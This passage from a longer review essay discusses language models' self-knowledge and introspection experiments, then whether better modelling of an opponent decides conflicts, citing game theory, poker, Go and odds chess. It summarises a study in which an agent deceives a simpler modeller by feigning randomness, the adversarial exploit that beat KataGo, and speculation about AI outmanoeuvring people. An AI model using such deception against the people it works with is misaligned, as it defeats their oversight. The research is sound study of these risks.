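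Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned by the fifth contract to accept about half of them, and its profits rose. It became more cautious but no better at telling the contracts apart, much like the very overconfident quiz player, who could already rank the questions and only needed more caution. GPT-4.1 stayed about as overconfident as before and made almost no profit. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so the main fault was in their self-models, not in how they used them.

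Models didn't reliably get better at predicting their own success as they worked through a task. In a third experiment, ten models worked on up to 500 software problems and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing success from failure after submitting an answer than they had been at the start.

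A newer model shows a similar pattern. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated how many it could resolve, but its confidence was useful for ranking them. A mathematician could use these estimates to decide which conjecture to try first, but not whether any was worth trying.

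### Detecting a change inside

A model could learn to predict its own success from its past results, as an outside observer could. To find out whether models can also detect their own internal states, researchers alter those states and ask the models about them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's internal activity. The models sometimes detected the change and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but the paper calls the ability "highly unreliable".

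A good test also needs trials in which nothing has changed, since otherwise a model that always claims to notice something would get a perfect score. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that they will add a concept in half the trials and nothing in the rest. A model that always says yes would then be wrong half the time.

A model may also contain information about a change to its own state without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers added a concept while the model processed some earlier text, removed the concept, and then asked the model whether they had added one. In the basic version of the test, the model's most likely answer was no, whether or not they had. But its intermediate layers showed signs that it had detected the change. The model seems to have had some information about its own state that it didn't use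 in its answer, much as agent C had the right figures for both routes but didn't compare them.

### Does self-knowledge rise with capability?

The evidence suggests that more capable models are sometimes better at judging whether their own answers are right, but not reliably. In ConfidenceBench, larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same generation and company. GPT-5 also scored better with standard or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121, where lower is better) than with low effort (0.141). But some of this may only show that the more capable models knew more answers. And Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, did worse than Google's previous generation.

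Barkan and colleagues tested how well models could tell the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, a measure that depends less on how many they solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their success on the software problems. In the experiments on internal states, the most capable models generally did best, but the results also depended on how developers had trained them after the initial stage.

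One possible reason is that a model can raise its score on many tests without learning anything about itself. If the quiz player raised her chance of getting each hard question right to 0.9, she could expect 7.0 from answering all ten, twice what she earned before with perfect self-knowledge. She would no longer need to know which questions to skip, unless she took a harder quiz.

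## When the better modeller defeats its opponent

In a conflict, each side's result depends on what the other does. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) consider two agents with conflicting goals in the same environment. If one scores much higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, they expect it to "typically succeed" and the other to fail. They reason that a more intelligent agent has more control over whatever matters to its goals.

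The claim comes with no proof or experiment, and it is hard to test. Nobody can calculate the scores, and the word "typically" allows exceptions, such as a chess computer that beats a higher-scoring agent at chess. So a single kind of contest can't refute it. But contests can show when a better model of the opponent, or of the game, leads to victory.

### Sixty per cent heads

In matching pennies, the game behind Hibbard's measure, suppose the first player wins a point from the second if their coins match and loses a point if they don't. If she plays heads with probability q and he plays heads with probability p, her average gain per round is:

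(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

If he plays heads 60% of the time and she knows it, she can always play heads and gain 0.2 points a round. If she tosses a coin instead, she gains nothing on average, but no opponent can gain from her either. The table shows what happens between these extremes.

| Her chance of playing heads | Average gain against 60% heads | Average loss if he learns her habit |
|---|---|---|
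| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Whichever row she chooses, she could lose five times as much as she could gain. Playing heads is therefore worthwhile only if she is more than five-sixths sure that he still has his old habit and hasn't started to exploit hers. He might even have planned this. He could play 60% heads for 100 rounds, losing about 20 points, and then switch to tails. If she took more than 20 rounds to react, he would come out ahead.

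She also has to discover the bias. If she picked the side that came up more often in the first 11 rounds, she would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

A player who never takes this risk can't expect to win a tournament. Borghetti (2008) points out in *Opponent Modeling in Interesting Adversarial Environments* that if everyone in a rock-paper-scissors tournament plays the equilibrium strategy, luck alone decides the ranking. A player who departs from it loses nothing on average against opponents who stick to it and may gain from those who don't, but she may need a long tournament to benefit. Suppose she plays matching pennies against eight coin-tossers and one player with the 60% bias, for 100 rounds each. She can expect to gain 20 points by exploiting the bias, while luck typically moves her total by about 30. With 1,000 rounds against each opponent, she can expect to gain 200 points,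 while luck typically moves her total by about 95.

### Thinking about what the opponent thinks

Predicting an opponent is harder if the opponent is also making predictions. de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, simulated players who reason about each other to different depths. A level-0 player assumes that the opponent will keep doing what she has done so far. A level-1 player can treat the opponent as a level-0 player who is responding to him, a level-2 player can treat her as a level-1 player, and so on. If both players have mostly chosen rock, the levels lead to these choices:

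| Level | Expects the opponent to play | Plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rock | Paper |
| 1 | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock |
| 3 | Rock | Paper |

The simulated players don't know their opponent's level, and they all begin by playing like level 0. Their confidence in a higher level rises when its prediction is right and those of the levels below it are wrong, and falls when its prediction is wrong. A learning speed between 0 and 1 sets how quickly their confidence changes.

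Each match lasted 20 rounds, and a player's score was his average result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In every match, one player could reason exactly one level deeper than the other.

| Match | Result for the deeper player |
|---|---|
| Level 1 against level 0 | Scores up to about 0.9, and wins on average if his learning speed is above 0.1 |
| Level 2 against level 1 | Does about as well, but needs a learning speed above 0.15 |
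| Level 3 against level 2 | Usually wins on average, but never scores as much as 0.3 |
| Level 4 against level 3 | Wins only if he learns faster |

Reasoning about the opponent helps a great deal at first, but additional levels soon stop helping. De Weerd and colleagues found almost the same pattern in a game with five moves, where the choices don't repeat until level 5. So the pattern probably isn't due to rock-paper-scissors having only three moves, which makes level 3 lead back to the same choice as level 0. They had earlier found diminishing returns in a bidding game too.

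More likely, the deeper players' models were not much more accurate. The level-3 player's model of a level-2 opponent leaves out the opponent's ability to fall back on level-1 reasoning. All the players also assume that their opponent learns as fast as they do. A level-3 player with a better model of a level-2 opponent might have won by more.

The value of a prediction also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, each of the five moves loses to two others, so a player who expects paper can reply with scissors or lizard. This makes the reply harder to predict, and the best score for level 1 against level 0 fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

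### People in unequal contests

In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had people play a repeated game with two actions. If both players followed the equilibrium strategy, they would earn the same amount, but one role was harder to play well. Players in the easier role should choose the action with the largest possible prize most often, while those in the harder role should choose it least often, because an opponent who expected it could take advantage.

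Only 15% of the players in the harder role won more points than their opponents. Those who seemed to model the opponent better came closer to equilibrium play and lost by less, but didn't earn significantly more points in total. In simulations, an agent in the harder role had to be a much more sophisticated modeller than its opponent to outscore it, even though the two roles are equal in equilibrium theory.

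This study can't show that better modelling caused the smaller losses, because the researchers inferred how well people modelled their opponents from the same choices that determined their scores. Borghetti's thesis avoids this problem by developing a measure of how well an agent predicts its opponent that doesn't depend on how well the agent plays.

### Fooling a simpler modeller

An agent with a deeper model of its opponent can also give the opponent false beliefs. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates this in the ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers the receiver a share. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

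The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or wants to keep as much as possible. Refusing a low offer can lead a selfish sender to offer more next time, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept any offer a random sender makes.

A sender that understands this can pretend to be random. It starts with a fairly generous offer, which the receiver thinks a selfish sender would be very unlikely to make. The receiver concludes that the sender is random and keeps accepting offers when they drop sharply. In the simulations, the deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

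The receiver updates its beliefs correctly, but none of its hypotheses is true. It compares only these hypotheses, so a run of low offers doesn't count as evidence against a random sender, because a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other. The run is still suspicious, because if a random sender chooses among eleven amounts from 0 to 1, the chance that six offers in a row are all 0.2 or less is about 1 in 2,400.

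Alon and colleagues therefore give the receiver a second check, which compares the sender's behaviour with what the receiver's model predicts. If the two differ too much, the receiver stops relying on its model and acts defensively, for example by refusing to play along. It doesn't have to work out what the sender is doing. In their simulations, this led to more equal results. A still more sophisticated sender could account for the check, but would then have to make its offers look random, which limits how much it can take.

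### Winning without a model of the opponent

The best-known victories of poker programs came from near-equilibrium play. In 2017 Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Each night it used the bets its opponents had made to choose which parts of its own strategy to improve, but it did this to make that strategy harder to beat, not to learn or exploit any player's habits.

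In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker by about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, again without adapting to them. The win was more surprising because, with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee against losing.

Equilibrium play can only break even in matching pennies, but it won so much at poker because poker offers many ways to make a mistake that loses money even against an opponent who isn't looking for it. Suppose the second player in matching pennies could also stand the coin on its edge, but would always lose a point to the first player by doing so. If he did this in one round out of ten, a first player who chose by tossing a coin would gain 0.1 points a round on average without predicting anything. In poker, folding a very strong hand is a mistake of this kind.

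Libratus still needed a detailed model of the game. To decide whether to call a large bet, it had to account for which hands a player might bet with and how often a good player would bluff with each. It modelled what a strong opponent could do rather than what its actual opponent tended to do. This suits play against experts, whose habits are hard to find and may change once someone starts to exploit them.

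Against weaker players, a program that looked for habits could win more. Borghetti's poker program, PokeMinn, improved its results by observing its opponents, even those trying to approximate equilibrium play. Such approximations have gaps, and a poker program can find some of them by watching. Borghetti also calculates limits on how much any opponent model of a given kind could be worth in simple games. These limits depend on the game and not on the opponent, so a designer can use them to decide how much effort to spend on predicting opponents.

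### How a weak program beat superhuman ones

In 2023 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human amateurs could beat their program, even though KataGo would easily beat those amateurs.

The program had a poor grasp of Go but an excellent model of its target, KataGo. When it searched through possible moves, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. In training, it found a situation that KataGo misjudged. The program let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the program's stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo usually didn't detect that the ring was in danger until it was too late to save. Searching further didn't fully solve the problem. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move, it lost about 72% of the games.

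People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 out of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. The trained program won only a few games in every hundred against two other superhuman programs, so most of its success depended on information about its target.

Several defences failed against new attacks. In 2024 a group that included Wang and Pelrine tested three of them by training a new attacker against each.

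| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions like those in the attack | 91% |
| Training it repeatedly against new attackers | 81% |
| Training a program with a different type of network | 78% |

Some of these defences worked against the original attack, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the same idea. The defended programs had learned to handle particular examples but had not fully learned to judge rings of stones.

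KataGo lost to a weaker Go player, but this may not be a counterexample to the claim of Everitt and colleagues. Both KataGo and a program that does little except beat it would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure, so the two may not differ enough for the claim to apply. The researchers, who are much more general agents than either program, won by studying KataGo, finding its weakness and building a program to exploit it. If they are counted as KataGo's opponent, the result supports the claim.

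The attacker could also play as many practice games as it needed while KataGo's network stayed the same, an advantage that neither side has in many conflicts. A human professional who lost to the same trick twice would probably start to look out for it. An agent that learns during a conflict is harder to exploit, even if it starts with the same weakness.

### Chess at odds

Chess players have long evened out games between unequal opponents by removing some of the stronger player's pieces. These games show how large a material disadvantage better play can overcome.

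*When do brains beat brawn in chess?* reports games that its writer, rated about 1100, played against the superhuman program Stockfish, which started without a rook. The writer needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. In the winning game, the writer got lucky in the opening, traded most of the pieces and slowly won a simple endgame. Trading helps the side with more pieces because it simplifies the position, leaving fewer ways to go wrong.

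Stockfish wasn't designed for such games. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* points out that programs that expect perfect replies play too cautiously when they start with fewer pieces, and that a program trained against a model of strong human players does much better. An invented example shows why. Suppose a program is losing and has two possible moves:

| Move | Against perfect play | Chance that a human opponent lets the win slip |
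|---|---|---|
| Trade queens | Loses in 60 moves | 10% |
| Keep the queens on | Loses in 30 moves | 40% |

In a lost chess position, a program that assumes perfect play calculates that trading queens and keeping them both lose, so it may trade to delay defeat. Against human opponents, a program with a good model of how people play keeps its queen and saves four times as many games.

Some versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, are trained in this way. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training a network on games against a program that imitated strong human play. Leela then beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match in which it started each game without a knight, winning 14 games, drawing 2 and losing 2. The program Komodo Dragon had also started without a knight in three earlier matches against grandmasters, in which it won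 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10.

Leela has since done well with larger handicaps. According to a forum post, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, it beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 9.5 to 4.5 in a match despite starting without a rook. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up only a knight. A queen is usually counted as nine pawns and a knight as three, so Leela started six pawns down. It still scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly against international masters, the rank below grandmaster.

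Kaufman then gave the players an extra second per move. Of the masters and grandmasters who tried, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best at fast chess, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. He said that his many games against another version of Leela that starts without its queen had helped him, so he too had learned about his particular opponent.

These results come from Leela's supporters, and nearly all the games were fast. Kaufman expects Leela to do noticeably worse with each extra minute its opponents get. In a slower test in Jerusalem in November 2025, 19 strong players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, mostly with a rook's advantage. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that a master with an extra rook can no longer count on beating such a program, even with this much time.

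Searching further can also worsen play when the model of the opponent is wrong. A comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, whose writer is unsure of the facts, describes an earlier version of the bot that played worse after searching more than about 1,000 positions. The network had learned moves that work against people, but the search looked for the best reply to each move and so rejected the best ones. The developers later added a setting called contempt, which makes the search model a weaker opponent.

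A program that exploits human mistakes takes a risk, like the player who always chooses heads. A post on Lichess, a free chess website, describes a game in which Leela retreated a knight to avoid a trade, although this objectively made its position worse. Against a perfect opponent, such moves would only make the program lose faster. But a perfect opponent with an extra rook would win anyway, so the program risks little by playing them. The side that starts ahead has less reason to take such risks.

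### Predicting a stronger mind

A weaker player generally can't predict what a stronger one will do next. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states this as a rule for any domain too complicated for perfect play. If someone could predict every move Deep Blue would make, she could play those moves herself and be as good as Deep Blue. So a weaker player can't predict all its moves, but she can still be nearly certain that it will win. The stronger she believes the program to be, the more confident she can be that it will win, even though she becomes less sure of its next move.

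One reader objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its program on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long to be useful in a game, so the principle has to assume limited time. The reader also doubts that Deep Blue is more intelligent than people and not just faster. But speed alone isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues mention an argument by the AI researcher Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human chess player, however fast the dog thought.

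Under this principle, a weaker player could still predict most of a stronger player's moves, and perhaps even the mistakes that would let her win. She could predict 90% of a chess champion's moves, since many are obvious, such as recapturing a queen. In a 40-move game, she would be wrong about four, and the champion could win because of those four. But Pelrine, who was much weaker at Go than the program he beat, knew what it would do when he began to surround its stones.

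Wolpert proved that two agents can't both be certain to predict each other, but his proof doesn't establish which of them will have the advantage. Vinge's principle suggests an answer when one agent is much better, but it concerns exact moves. A weaker agent can protect itself without predicting those moves. The receiver described by Alon and colleagues does this by noticing that something is wrong and refusing to go along with it.

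### How far ahead a better model can see

Outside games, the environment may be too unpredictable for a better model to help much. In *Prediction and Adaptation in an Evolving Chaotic Environment*, Hübler and Pines study agents that try to predict a simple chaotic system. Its state y is a number between 0 and 1, and the next state is:

p × y × (1 − y)

For large enough values of p, the system is usually chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state soon becomes a large error in the forecast. If p is 4, the error doubles at each step on average. An agent that knows the starting state to within 0.001 loses track of the system after about 10 steps, and making its measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about 10 more.

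An extra 10 steps of prediction could still decide a conflict. A general who can forecast the weather six days ahead may beat one who can forecast it three days ahead if the battle takes place on day five. If the battle is a month away, neither has a useful forecast, so the first general has no advantage from forecasting.

More complicated models don't necessarily help either. Hübler and Pines found that in a rapidly changing environment, the best predictors had few parameters and used only recent data, because older data described a system that no longer existed.

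The agents in the study could both forecast the system and influence it to make it easier to predict. But with two such agents, each one's attempts at control made the system harder for the other to understand. When both used ordinary learning strategies, the result was chaos. When they could recognise each other's presence and learn in a new way, one sometimes led while the other followed. Neither defeated the other, and both predicted better than they did in the chaos.

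An agent can also choose plans that don't depend on accurate forecasts. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds, and on a wheel with a single zero it keeps about 2.7% of what people bet. If it has enough money to cover its losses on bad nights, it will almost certainly make a profit. Chaos therefore limits the advantage of seeing further ahead, but not of knowing the odds and preparing for several outcomes.

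### Intelligence and power

Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, thinks something is wrong with defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, because the most powerful people would then be the most intelligent, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. If we instead define intelligence as something like skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, since physicists, as he puts it, "are not running the world".

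Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get many people to work together. A president can order an army to move because people accept the office, not because he outwits each soldier. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because they are designed to reward strategic reasoning. In his view, intelligence benefits societies more than individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat their competitors in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everybody.

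A reader of Patel's essay replies that this comparison depends on how people differ. A brilliant physicist may understand little about politics, and a powerful politician may not see what physics makes possible. An AI could have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of copies that work together towards the same goals. The reader adds that groups with more collective intelligence have generally prevailed over others when they had the means to use it. Patel's example of Britain would then be evidence that intelligence does lead to power, provided that many intelligent agents cooperate.

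Patel's argument against the definition is weaker than his argument about power. Legg and Hutter's formula scores a policy across all environments, and a person's office, wealth and allies are part of the environment, just as an agent's legs are. To compare Stalin with a physicist by this standard, we would need to know how well each would do in the other's position and in many others. Stalin's success in his own position is only weak evidence of how he would do elsewhere.

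Luck also matters. If 1,024 equally able people competed for power in a knockout tournament, one of them would win ten contests in a row and might look like a genius. Part of politicians' skill is also modelling other people, such as predicting who will stay loyal. Patel's alternative definition leaves out this skill, although Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes it.

However, this defence of the definition makes the claim about conflict less certain. If authority and wealth belong to the environment, an agent can be much more intelligent than its opponent and still start from a much worse position. Everitt and colleagues' claim is plausible on average over many starting positions, but whether the more intelligent agent wins a particular conflict depends on how far behind it starts. In chess, people can measure that disadvantage fairly well by removing pieces. Nobody has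 a similar measure for politics or war, where the sides may not even agree on what counts as an advantage.

An agent may also be able to improve its position, as someone with no authority can sometimes earn it, but it may have to limit itself to do so. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might want to change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. If others can't tell whether it has really changed, they may have reason to refuse to deal with it because it is good at predicting and influencing them.
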